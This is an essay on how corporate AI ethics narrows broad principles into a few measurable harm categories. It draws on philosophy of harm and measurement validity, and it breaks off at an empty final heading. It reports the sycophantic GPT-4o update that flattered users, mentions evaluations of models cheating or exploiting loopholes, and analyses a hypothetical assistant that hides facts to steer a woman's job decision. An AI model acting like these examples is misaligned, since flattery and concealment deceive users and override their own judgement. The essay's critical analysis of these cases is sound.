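# What gets lost when corporate AI ethics narrows to a few measurable harms

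## Corporate AI ethics and the claim that it has narrowed

Corporate AI ethics is the work companies do to keep the AI systems they build and sell from causing harm or injustice. It includes published principles, the staff responsible for them, product reviews before release, and the tests reviewers rely on. The principles cover broad subjects such as human rights, fairness and benefit to society. The tests are much more specific, and many of those for language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, check whether the model will produce a few kinds of bad text or images. Critics argue that the tests leave out much of what companies promise because it is hard to measure.

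### From principles to tests

Companies began publishing ethical principles for AI around 2016, and a few had set up ethics boards before that. Peter Asaro, a scholar of media and technology, traces the history in a 2024 essay for Public Seminar. When Google entered talks in 2013 to buy the British AI company DeepMind, DeepMind's founders made an internal ethics review board a condition of the sale. Google disclosed almost nothing about the board's work. Google published its own principles in 2018, during an employee protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. The principles included a pledge not to develop weapons. Within a few years there were well over 100 sets of AI principles.

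Such principles are abstract and bind nobody, as Asaro points out, and they give engineers little help with design choices. Somebody inside the company has to turn them into instructions. In Data & Society's *Too Big a Word* (2020), Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf call the employees who do this "ethics owners". They work between the legal and product teams, run review boards, and answer to colleagues and the public for what the company builds. Their position is not always secure. By Asaro's account, Microsoft created AI ethics groups in 2017 and disbanded them in 2023. Yet Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* for 2026 describes a chief responsible AI officer, a central review before release, and an internal rulebook that more than 80 employees helped to rewrite.

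Companies publish their test results mainly in the system card, a document released with a model that also describes the tests. The format goes back to a 2019 research paper that proposed "nutrition labels" for AI models. According to Google (2024), companies across the industry then adopted them. Google calls its own version a model card.

### One company's principles beside its tests

Google's current *AI Principles* have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google commits to building AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and to oversight in line with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. The principles also include commitments to avoid unfair bias, promote privacy and security, and respect intellectual property, but no pledge about weapons.

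Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has a section entitled "Ethics and Content Safety". In it the company lists the kinds of content that its safety policies aim to prevent:

- child sexual abuse material and exploitation
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as the promotion of suicide
- harassment
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus

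Each of these is a harm category, a named type of bad outcome for which a company writes rules and tests. Other companies have similar lists. Microsoft filters text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each at one of four severity levels.

The six categories cover rather little of what is in the principles. Hate speech partly corresponds to unfair bias, but no category corresponds to privacy, human rights, social responsibility or the balance of benefit over risk. In its first Gemini paper, which HackerNoon has reprinted, Google named factual accuracy and "fairness and inclusion" among its policy areas, and neither phrase appears in the 2025 list. This is weak evidence of narrowing over time, because Google introduced both lists with "including" and may have left things out of either. Google DeepMind also held "Ethics & Safety Reviews" before it released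 Gemini 3 Pro, but the card does not describe what the reviewers discussed.

Tests for different categories of harm take several forms. A benchmark gives every model the same questions and scores the answers by a fixed rule. One example is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that Microsoft has helped extend to six locales in Asia. In red teaming, people or other AI systems attack a model to find out how it fails, without a fixed set of questions. At Google DeepMind, specialists from outside the development team look for ways to make Gemini break its policies.

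Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also test, among other things, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They run alignment evaluations too, which test whether a model's own conduct and aims match what its developers intend. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for instance, Google assesses whether the model cheats, exploits loopholes in its task or oversteps what it was asked to do. Alignment evaluations differ from tests of what a model can do, though the labels sometimes blur the difference. Under the heading "Misalignment", the Gemini 3 Pro card lists how many stealth challenges the model solved (one of four). This measures skill, which a model could have without any inclination to use it.

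### What a test can decide

How much a test affects a release depends on what the company has agreed to do with the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about the company's own arrangements. It explains what went wrong with a late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what pleased them at the expense of what was true or useful. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout.

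Some of OpenAI's tests were gating measures, meaning that their results could by rule delay or stop a release, and these dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. Google DeepMind likewise required Gemini 3 Pro to meet set thresholds in child-safety tests before launch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that tests show has reached a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. These rules still leave room for judgement. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Reaching a threshold also does not necessarily prevent a model's release. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had become the first to reach the still higher "Critical" level for cyberattack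 skills, which meant that stronger safeguards were required.

Other results, called reported measures, appear in a system card without any rule that ties them to the release. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.9% better than its predecessor on the tone of its refusals, but did not say what score would have blocked the release. The model's automated safety score for replies to images got 3.1% worse. Staff reviewed the flagged replies by hand, judged the losses to be overwhelmingly false alarms or minor, and the release went ahead. In early 2025, OpenAI similarly used its tests for deception and hallucination (a model's confident statement of things that are untrue) more to follow its overall progress than to stop a launch.

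Other work stays in the research department. OpenAI had researchers studying mirroring, a model's tendency to reflect users back to themselves, and emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of this work was yet part of the process for approving a release.

The status of a measure can change. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when its only evidence was rough proxies or testers' impressions. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing among the steps the company takes when it first deploys a model internally.

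### Omission, substitution and displacement

The narrowing claim is that when a company turns broad principles into tests, moral considerations that are hard to score lose influence over what it releases, and that they lose it *because* they are hard to score. A short list of harm categories is not by itself evidence of this, since the company may have thought about the missing considerations and judged them minor, or left them to someone else. The loss can take three forms, and each requires different evidence.

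Omission occurs when a consideration plays no part in a decision because it has no measure. An example would be a release approved on good test results even though people in the company knew of a problem that no test covered. The GPT-4o update comes close. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time, but no test in the release process tracked it. The standard tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but a few expert testers felt that something about the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update and later called the decision wrong. This is only a partial example of omission, because the people who decided weighed the testers' unease against the numbers before setting it aside. A company that held back a release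 over a worry it could not quantify would be counter-evidence.

In substitution, the consideration has a measure, but the measure captures only part of it. The evidence for substitution is a system that scores well but does badly by the standard the score is supposed to represent. Suppose fairness is measured by testing for hate speech. Asaro describes a program that sets salary offers by learning from past pay, and so offers women less because earlier employers did. It could do this for years without producing a hateful word. Something similar happened when OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update, adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that shaped the model. These ratings are often a fair guide to whether an answer helped, but people also tend to reward agreement. Substitution is harder to notice than omission because anyone who sees a score labeled "fairness" will assume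 that somebody has dealt with fairness.

Displacement happens when the time and money a company spends on measured concerns takes away from work on unmeasured ones. Showing this would require budgets, staff numbers or research agendas over several years in which unmeasured work shrank as measured work grew, and some reason to think the two were connected. Companies publish very little of this information. Microsoft's decision to disband its ethics groups in 2023 fits the pattern, but one cannot tell whether it was displacement without knowing what the groups had been doing and who took over their work.

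Some of the narrowing may also happen before anyone writes a test. *The Ethics of AI Business Practices* (Attard-Frost, 2022) reviews 47 sets of AI guidelines from governments, companies and civil society. They focused mainly on technical matters, such as a system's data and categories, and much less on how companies behave, including their secrecy and their readiness to make decisions based on speculative promises of benefit. Because the principles covered these concerns only thinly to begin with, comparing principles with tests will miss them, and the difficulty of scoring things before a release can hardly be the whole explanation for their absence.

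### A division of labour

A short list of measurable harms can have an innocent explanation. Tests before release work well for problems that appear in a single reply, that staff can recheck in every new version, and that engineers can fix within days or weeks. Many serious moral questions don't meet these conditions. For example, nobody could find out in the two weeks before a launch whether a chatbot will weaken a profession over ten years, and it would be odd to delay the launch for the answer. Legislators, a company's policy staff, or researchers who can follow users over time may be better able to address such questions.

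The large companies also address concerns that fall outside their harm categories. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page lists separate teams for technical safety, ethics, governance, security and public engagement, along with a council on extreme risks led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices line up with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Google describes a four-phase process that runs from early research to monitoring after launch, and says people have come to associate AI responsibility with avoiding risks when it should also include improving lives. On this account, the six harm categories are only one part of Google's ethics.

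If companies have divided the work of AI ethics among teams rather than narrowed it, a concern that belongs to one team should still be able to change or delay another team's product, or have some consequence after release. An organisation chart doesn't show whether this happens. At OpenAI in April 2025, researchers were studying emotional reliance, but the people approving a model that could encourage it had no results from them to look at. This was only one release, and OpenAI then promised to change its process, but it suggests examining in other cases whether concerns get from the teams that understand them to the people who can act on them.

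### Ethics washing

Critics of corporate AI ethics often make a different and harsher charge of "ethics washing," meaning that companies put on a show of concern to improve their image and keep regulators away. Asaro makes this charge explicitly, arguing that the published principles served companies' public image, that outsiders could not check how anyone applied them, and that the aim was to avoid binding law. He extends it to the preoccupation with distant dangers from superintelligent machines, which he thinks lets companies avoid questions about their current business.

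Ethics washing is a claim about motives, but ethics could narrow even in a company where everyone means well. Moss and Metcalf, researchers at Data & Society, help to explain how. They find that people mean four things by "ethics" in the technology industry: moral justice, corporate values, legal risk and compliance. Outsiders mostly care about justice, while ethics owners inside a company mostly have the tools of compliance, such as documentation, testing and review, because large organisations use these to get everyone to take part and to make someone answerable. Moss and Metcalf grant that such procedures can serve as ethics washing, but argue that people who want justice probably can't achieve their bold aims without them.

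An employee who wants a product team to take fairness seriously has good reason to bring it a number, but the number will cover only the part of fairness she can measure. Ethics can narrow in this way even when everyone involved is sincere. The two charges also need different evidence. A company's lobbying records might show that its principles were for display, but a researcher would want the minutes of its release meetings to find out whether its ethics had narrowed.

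## Harm, and moral considerations that are not harms

Companies usually describe the things they test for as harms. Moral philosophers disagree about what harm is, and they regard it as only one of the ways conduct can be bad. A review built around harm categories will therefore leave out any serious moral consideration that isn't a harm, however good its tests are.

### Two accounts of harm

On the dominant account of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone overall if and only if that person would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015) defends this account in *Harm*. Suppose a chatbot tells a man to take too much of a medicine and he falls ill. To decide whether the advice harmed him, we compare his illness with the health he would have had without the advice. Fault, intentions and rights are not part of the comparison.

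The account has trouble with failures to help. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker talks him into keeping them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him, but most people would say that Batman merely failed to give him something. Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin, provided he would otherwise have given him the clubs, but thinks the harm was slight. He suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they also think it is wrong.

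Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, defined harm as a setback to someone's interests that also violates that person's rights without justification or excuse. Spena (2010) discusses this account in *Harmless Rapes?*. A café owner who loses her customers to a better café next door has suffered a setback, but nobody has wronged her, so nobody has harmed her in Feinberg's sense.

People can suffer terribly when nobody has wronged them. Bradley, whom Hanna follows on this point, mentions earthquakes and attackers whose victims injure them in justified self-defence. A falling boulder hurts a person in the same way whether or not someone pushed it. Feinberg granted that an earthquake does enormous harm in the ordinary sense of the word, but distinguished this from the usual legal sense. The legal sense would be awkward for a company that builds chatbots, because the man who took too much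 medicine might not count as harmed if its engineers had taken every reasonable precaution.

### Wrongs without harm

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines someone who lets himself into your home while you are out and naps in your bed. He does no damage to the lock, lays his own sheets over yours, wears a hairnet and leaves everything clean. You are no worse off, but he has wronged you, because you are entitled to decide who sleeps in your bed. Ripstein concludes that liberals should give up the idea that the law may forbid only what is harmful, and should base the law instead on people's independence from one another, which he calls their sovereignty.

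Courts already recognise wrongs of this sort, including in a case against Google. A Google employee taking pictures for Street View went past a "No Trespassing" sign onto the land of Aaron and Christine Boring, a Pittsburgh couple. The trial court dismissed their trespass claim because they had not alleged any damage. According to Harvard Law School, a federal appeals court revived the claim in 2010 because Pennsylvania law requires no proof of damage for a trespass.

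Spena's article is mainly about a more serious example than the nap or the photograph, which comes from John Gardner and Stephen Shute. A man rapes an unconscious woman who never learns of it, and her life goes on exactly as before. Gardner and Shute define harm as a change for the worse in someone's life or prospects, so by their definition he has not harmed her, though he has plainly done her a grave wrong. They argue that the wrong must exist before the victim has any feelings about it. People who discover that they have been raped feel violated, and if the wrong consisted only in such feelings, the feelings would have nothing to be about and the victim would be irrational to have them.

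Deception can also wrong a person while leaving her better off. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Richard Arneson imagines exaggerating the dangers of smoking to a woman called Sally so that she won't smoke. If the lie works, she is probably healthier for it. But Sally had her own view of how to weigh the pleasure of smoking against the risk, and the liar has replaced it with his own. Arneson asks whether such a lie might be acceptable. Even someone who answers yes can agree that the lie, unlike telling Sally the truth, needs a justification.

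Some moral faults involve neither a harm nor a wrong to anyone in particular. Spena uses Jeremy Waldron's example of a lottery winner who spends everything on racehorses and champagne and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. The charity had no right to his money, but he is mean. A person can also have a defect of character without acting badly, like a flatterer whose friends all happen to deserve his praise.

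Social arrangements can also be unjust when no single act within them is. Suppose every employer in a city prefers applicants without gaps in their work history. Each has a sensible reason, and any one rejection leaves the applicant free to try elsewhere, but people who spent years caring for a sick parent can't find work anywhere. Someone who examined the rejections one at a time would find nothing to correct. Spena discusses a simpler case, in which many people pollute a river in amounts too small to matter individually, but each act still does a little of the damage.

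### The job-advice case

A woman asks an AI assistant whether she should leave her job. From what she has told it, the assistant judges that she would be happier elsewhere, so it hides from her that she will lose a pension if she leaves this year and that her manager has hinted at a promotion in emails the assistant can read. Everything it does tell her is true. She resigns, and a year later she is happier than if she had stayed.

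The counterfactual account compares how she fared with how she would have fared if the assistant had given her both sides. She might have stayed, and would now be less happy. Or she might have weighed the pension and the promotion and left anyway, and would be about as happy as she is. Either way, the concealment did not harm her overall. It may have harmed her in one respect, since she lost the pension. *What it means for an event to harm* calls this *pro tanto* harm, meaning that she would have been better off in some respect if the event had not occurred. But she would have lost the same pension if honest advice had persuaded her to leave, so losing the money cannot be what is wrong with the dishonest advice.

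This verdict depends on equating well-being with happiness, and other theories of well-being give different results. Some utilitarians hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are fulfilled, whether or not she knows that they are. On this view, if the woman strongly wants to make her own decisions knowing the facts, the assistant has frustrated that desire and harmed her in that respect. Classical utilitarians, who care about experiences, would disagree. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* explains that, on their view, an unfulfilled desire does no harm to someone who never finds out. The counterfactual account is supposed to be neutral between such theories. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that this neutrality is an illusion, and in this case one certainly can't reach a verdict without choosing a theory of well-being.

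Anyone outside the story would also be unable to know how the woman would have fared in the job she left. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at LSE, argues that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without the harmful act. The counterfactual account counts advice as harmful only if the person would have been better off without it, so if he is right, the account would fail to count much bad career advice as harmful.

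Feinberg's account of harm requires both a setback to a person's interests and a violation of her rights. The violation is fairly easy to find, if someone who asks for advice has a right that the adviser not conceal what matters to her decision. The setback is harder to find, because Feinberg took a person's overall interest to consist in the harmonious advancement of all her particular interests, and on the whole the woman's have advanced. She has therefore been wronged but not harmed in Feinberg's sense. One could answer that the assistant set back her interest in running her own life. This is plausible, but one must first decide that control over one's life counts as an interest separate from everything it is useful for.

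Even if the assistant did not harm her, it wronged her. She asked for help with a decision that was hers, and the assistant made the decision and arranged the facts so that she would agree with it. If she found a record of this two years later, she could be glad she left and still be angry. Gardner and Shute's argument applies here too, because her anger would make no sense unless the assistant had wronged her before she found out.

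Risk explains only part of her anger. An assistant that hides things from people could eventually do one of them serious damage. But if it predicted people's happiness much better than they could, the risk would be lower when it decided for them. Many people would object just as strongly, perhaps more so, even though the assistant had good grounds for never consulting them.

If the assistant steers a million people in the same way, it wrongs each of them as much as before, just as Ripstein's nap is equally objectionable whether one person takes it or many do. But some of them will also be harmed, because no assistant is always right. If it misjudges one user in a hundred, 10,000 people leave jobs in which they would have been happier, and these are harms on the counterfactual account. One company's idea of a good working life would also have replaced a million separate judgements. That is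 an unjust concentration of power even if every prediction is correct, and nobody could find it by reading one conversation.

### The argument from harmless wrongs

These cases support a short argument:

1. Some serious wrongs are not harms.
2. Reviewers who ask only about harms will not find wrongs that are not harms.
3. So reviewers who ask only about harms will miss some serious wrongs.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The wrong in Ripstein's nap example is too minor to show that some harmless wrongs are serious, but Gardner and Shute's example does show this on any account that ties harm to the course of the victim's life. One can accept this and still base morality on people's interests. According to *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, harmless wrongs are a problem for interest-based theories only if one adds a significant assumption about how interests and wrongs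 are related.

Real reviewers may not ask only about harms. Google's list for Gemini 3 Pro includes sexually explicit content, which does not necessarily leave an adult who asked for it worse off. Feinberg had a principle for offence separate from his principle for harm. The six categories on Google's list seem to have more in common as things a reviewer can recognise in a single reply than as harms. If so, companies leave out the job-advice case mainly because it is hard to recognise, as the narrowing claim would lead us to expect, and not because they believe that only harm matters.

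Gardner and Shute also offer a way to prohibit harmless wrongs while asking only about harm. They think a law against a harmless act is legitimate if *not* having the law would lead to harm. A company could reason that assistants that hide information will usually leave people worse off, and forbid all of them to do it. The assistant in the job case would then have broken a rule even though it did the woman good. Spena objects that this makes harm too easy to find. Social life would be worse if everyone constantly interrupted everyone else, so on this reasoning the state could make interrupting a crime. That is worrying for criminal law, but hardly for a company's rules about its own product. In practice, though, a company can't forbid hidden steering until someone thinks of it as a type of conduct, and reviewers who look for bad outcomes have little reason to think of it when the conversations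 they read end well.

There is also a respectable case for putting harm first. John Stuart Mill held that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Edwards explains in *Harm Principles* that this is a limit on coercion, and that one argument for such a limit is that criminal law itself does a lot of damage, for example through prison and lost careers. A weaker version of this argument applies when a company has its model refuse users' requests. A refusal restricts the user, so it is sensible to require some prospect of harm first. But the argument does not apply to how an assistant treats the person it is advising, because requiring the assistant to mention the pension takes away nobody's freedom.

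### Stretching the word

The main objection to the argument is that "harm" can be defined broadly enough to cover these cases. If losing control over one's own decisions is a harm, then the assistant harmed the woman, and a company only needs to add that harm to its list. Some writers on AI ethics already use the word this way. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) defines ethical harm as "any adverse effect or damage" to individuals, groups, systems or environments. Its list of more than 66 types includes water-system failures, breaches of trust, and the loss of individual control, agency and choice.

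Spena broadens the word "harm" in a more disciplined way, defining it as the infringement of a right. On this definition, the napper harms you by using your bed, and the rapist harms the unconscious woman even if she never finds out. Some immoral acts, like the lottery winner's, infringe nobody's rights, so he would not count them as harms.

But stretching the word "harm" loses the agreed tests that made it useful. People who disagree about morality can often agree that a man is ill and that he would not have been ill without the wrong dose. To agree on whether someone has infringed his rights, they must first agree on which rights he has. Spena quotes the legal philosopher Antony Duff's warning that a principle permitting punishment only for harm will restrain people very little if they call every wrong they want to punish a harm. Holtug (2002), in *Harm Principle*, finds that the principle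 protects too little liberty if any negative effect on a person counts as harm, and that building moral judgements into the definition doesn't make the principle acceptable either.

Two reviewers could read the transcript of the job advice and disagree about whether to tick "loss of agency and choice" on their forms. One might tick it because the assistant hid the pension. The other might leave it blank because the woman made up her own mind and was pleased with the result. They couldn't use the definition to decide who is right. Khan and Prithula rated each broad category of harm by how directly eleven ethical theories condemn it, and the category that contains loss of agency scored 2.27 out of 3. But this score measures how widely the theories disapprove of the category, which doesn't help a reviewer decide whether a particular conversation belongs in it.

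This reply has limits, because people also disagree about ordinary harm categories. They argue over what counts as hate speech, yet companies still write rules for it and train reviewers to apply them. Companies could do the same for hidden steering, and then it would matter very little whether they called it a harm. The danger is that a company broadens its definition of harm and changes nothing else. Its documents would then say that it reviews for loss of autonomy, while its reviewers substituted the old check for people who had been made ill or upset.

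### Counting every outcome

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by how good or bad their outcomes are for everyone, have less reason than most to care about the definition of harm. Alastair Norcross argues that, fundamentally, no acts really harm anyone, although the word "harm" remains useful in conversation. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him. Some supporters of the counterfactual account also propose giving harm a smaller role in ethics than philosophers usually do, but *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that the most elaborate defence of this proposal fails.

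A consequentialist would object that a review that looks only for harms counts too few outcomes. It leaves out the benefits that people miss out on, and it may leave out the effect on the woman's next decision if she gets used to having the assistant decide for her. It also leaves out effects on other people, such as users who hear about the case and stop trusting good advice. A consequentialist who added all this up could well favour a strict rule against hiding information, especially since assistants will sometimes be wrong about what makes people happy. But if the total still came out in the assistant's favour, the consequentialist would have to conclude that the assistant had done nothing wrong. Many people find that hard to accept, though it is less strange than it looks, because real cases are rarely so free of side effects.

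Consequentialists and their critics can therefore agree that a harm-only review misses things, but they would fix it differently. A consequentialist would want the company to follow its users for longer and record more of what happens to them. Someone who sides with Ripstein would expect even a complete record to miss the woman's complaint, which is about how she came to her decision. To act on that complaint, reviewers would need to know what the assistant left out of its advice, and they could not learn this by asking her whether she was happy.

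## Turning a moral concern into a number

To find out whether an assistant misleads people or treats them unfairly, reviewers have to decide what to look for and how to count it. Social scientists have made such decisions for decades when studying things nobody can observe directly, such as democracy and social class. They use the term "operationalization" for the steps that turn an abstract concern into something people can observe and score. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing AI is the same kind of problem. It adapts a framework that *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) developed for political science. The framework has four levels: a background concept, which covers everything people mean by a word; an explicit definition; an instrument for applying the definition, such as instructions for human raters; and the scores.

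### Fairness in four steps

Suppose a company promises that its chatbot will be fair. Fairness is a broad background concept. People may mean that a system should treat similar individuals alike, work equally well for different groups, follow a fair procedure, or help to repair past injustice. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) calls fairness "essentially contested" because its meanings vary with context and sometimes conflict. The company can already lose some of these meanings at this stage by asking too few people. Engineers who list them alone may not think of the rejected job applicant who mainly wants to know why.

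When the company chooses a definition, it gives up most of the concept. Suppose it decides that the chatbot is fair if it doesn't demean social groups. Wallach and colleagues, who use demeaning text as their running example, show how many choices still remain. The company must pick the groups, perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It must also describe demeaning text, perhaps as text that likens a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The definition then excludes slurs, every other group, and the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". It also excludes everything to do with who gets what, so the salary program that Asaro described, which offers women less, would pass.

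Another definition of fairness would keep more of the moral concern. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, start from the features that justify treating people differently, such as need or merit. People who are alike in those features should face the same spread of benefits and harms, whatever their group. In symbols, F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d), where F is the spread, b is the benefit or harm, d stands for those features, and s and s′ are two groups. To apply this to a chatbot, the company could have equally qualified men and women ask for help with a job application and compare the help they get. This is more work than counting insults, because someone has to judge what good help is and which differences between users should matter.

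Choosing a definition is a moral decision even when it looks technical. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, defined as being arrested again within two years. Julia Angwin and colleagues showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups.

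Both sides of a dispute over whether a tool is fair can have their facts right. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 of 100 in another, and that a tool flags 80% of those who will and 20% of those who won't. Its error rates are the same for both groups. It flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 32 in the second, 16 of them correctly. A flag is therefore right 80% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool can't equalise both its error rates and the share of its flags that are correct. Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing between these measures means choosing which values to uphold, and that the mathematics hides this choice from the people it affects most.

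To build an instrument, the company has to decide who will read the chatbot's replies. Linguists know the patterns, members of the chosen groups may notice things that others miss, and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, cost the least. All of them need written instructions with examples. The resulting number leaves out anything the raters can't reliably recognise. It also leaves out severity if the company only counts phrases, because a reply that likens disabled people to vermin then counts the same as a thoughtless remark.

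Wallach and colleagues note that people often go back and revise the definition because of cost and feasibility. If raters keep disagreeing about "inspirational", the easiest solution is to take it off the list, which narrows the concept to what is easier to measure.

Finally, the raters score a sample of replies. Suppose they find 12 demeaning phrases in 1,000 replies, or 1.2 per hundred. The figure would be the same whether four phrases concerned each of three groups or all 12 concerned disabled people. It also depends on the sample, since polite questions may draw out fewer such phrases than the questions real users ask. A reader who sees only "1.2" in a system card can't tell which groups the phrases concerned or what kinds of questions were in the sample.

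AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test without defining the concept, according to Wallach and colleagues. Someone still decides what the concept means, but those decisions are embedded in code and rating instructions, where people without technical training can't easily argue with them.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is meant to measure. It differs from reliability, which is whether repeated measurement gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach mention Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, who got 6 out of 100 from a teacher-rating program one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the score was unreliable. But a reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. For example, bathroom scales give much the same reading every morning, but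 weight is a poor measure of fitness.

Nobody has a list of true fairness scores to check a new measure against, so researchers have to collect several kinds of evidence. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven, which apply to the demeaning-text score as follows:

| Kind of validity | Question | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the list has no slurs |
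| Content | Does it cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else? | Members of a group name a kind of insult that the definition omits |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same concept? | A second test for the same patterns gives very different scores |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other concepts? | The score simply rises and falls with general hostility |
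| Predictive | Does it predict other things that go with the concept? | The score is no higher when users' questions mention the groups |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what people already know about the concept? | Demeaning text is a common cause of complaints, but the score is unrelated to them |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | A filter based on the score blocks disabled users who want help writing about their own lives |

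A measure can do well on some checks and still fail badly. American health systems use computer programs to find the patients with the greatest needs and give them extra care, but many of these programs predict which patients will cost the most. Black patients had cost less than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care. Jacobs and Wallach report that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one program and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. The measure looked reasonable because cost is easy to record and tends to rise with need. Comparing it with a second program would not have exposed the problem if that program also relied on cost.

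Validity is a matter of degree and depends on how a measure is used. The demeaning-text score might be valid enough for engineers to detect that a new version has got worse in some way, but far from valid enough to support the claim "our chatbot is fair".

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

A sound measure can also become unreliable because a company relies on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them to control the economy. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

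A score can stop reflecting the moral concern behind it even if nobody cheats. Among chatbots that haven't been trained to avoid likening people to animals, those that rarely do so are probably more respectful in other ways too. But if engineers train a model until it never makes the comparison, it may express the same contempt in politer words. Its improved score would then be a poor measure of respect. OpenAI may have run into this problem when it trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings.

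In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the American psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples, which *Campbell's Law* retells, is judging a police force by the share of crimes it solves. Officers can raise the share by not recording a complaint until they have solved it, or by pressing suspects to confess to crimes they did not commit in exchange for a plea bargain. Both practices make the policing worse as well as the statistics.

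A company can guard against Goodhart's law by keeping some tests that nobody trains on and checking whether scores on them rise along with the target. These tests won't help much against Campbell's law if the people who run them gain from a good result, so the company also needs scorers whose pay and standing don't depend on the result. Neither law applies when the only way to raise a score is to do the thing it measures. For example, a typing test still measures typing speed when people practise for it.

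### Value capture

Goodhart and Campbell assume that people know what they want and that the measure fails to track it, while the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen examines cases where the measure changes what people want. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming, and who meets a simplified version of them, often a number supplied by an institution. Value capture happens when that simplified version, unchanged, comes to dominate the person's decisions. A relative of Nguyen's went on holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, and they skipped the opera and cancelled dinners because they hadn't walked enough steps. He guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

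Nguyen distinguishes this from a response to incentives. After *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking American law schools, many schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor communities nearby, because they lost donations and applicants when they fell in the rankings. Administrators may have kept their old values and given in to pressure. But many students seem to have started caring about the rankings directly and assuming that the best school for them was the highest-ranked one they could get into. If the rankings lost their influence over donors and employers, the administrators could go back to their missions, but these students would still want the top school.

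Nguyen calls the version of value capture most relevant to AI companies "application capture". People still describe their values in the old terms, but use the metric to decide whether they have lived up to them. An academic says, sincerely, that she cares about truth, but judges her own papers by their citations. An ethics reviewer could likewise believe in fairness but in practice call a model fair whenever it scores below 1.2. Asking the reviewer about her values would not reveal this. One would have to watch what she did when the score was good but something else seemed wrong. If she regularly checked the score against her wider idea of fairness, and was willing to stop using the score, she would be treating it as a stand-in, which Nguyen does not count as value capture.

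He argues that institutional metrics are narrow for a good reason. Large organisations need numbers that many people can apply in the same way and understand without knowing the circumstances. The English once measured land in hides, a hide being the amount an average family needed to live on. It was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only locals could say how large one was. Officials far away can check how many acres a piece of land covers, but they can't tell from the acreage how many people it will feed.

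People also leave out what they can't measure when they set their own targets. Nguyen gives a slightly fictionalised example from his university, where humanities staff agreed to press for 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked more creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but these were not on the list because nobody had a way to track them over the years.

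Nguyen accepts that metrics are sometimes worth the nuance they lose, as with vaccination or carbon emissions, where people need a clear shared target. AI companies can make a similar case for their short lists of measurable harms. Thousands of engineers can't coordinate if each relies on a private sense of what respect requires, and outsiders can hold a company to a number much more easily than to an ideal.

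### Ten hours and two concerns

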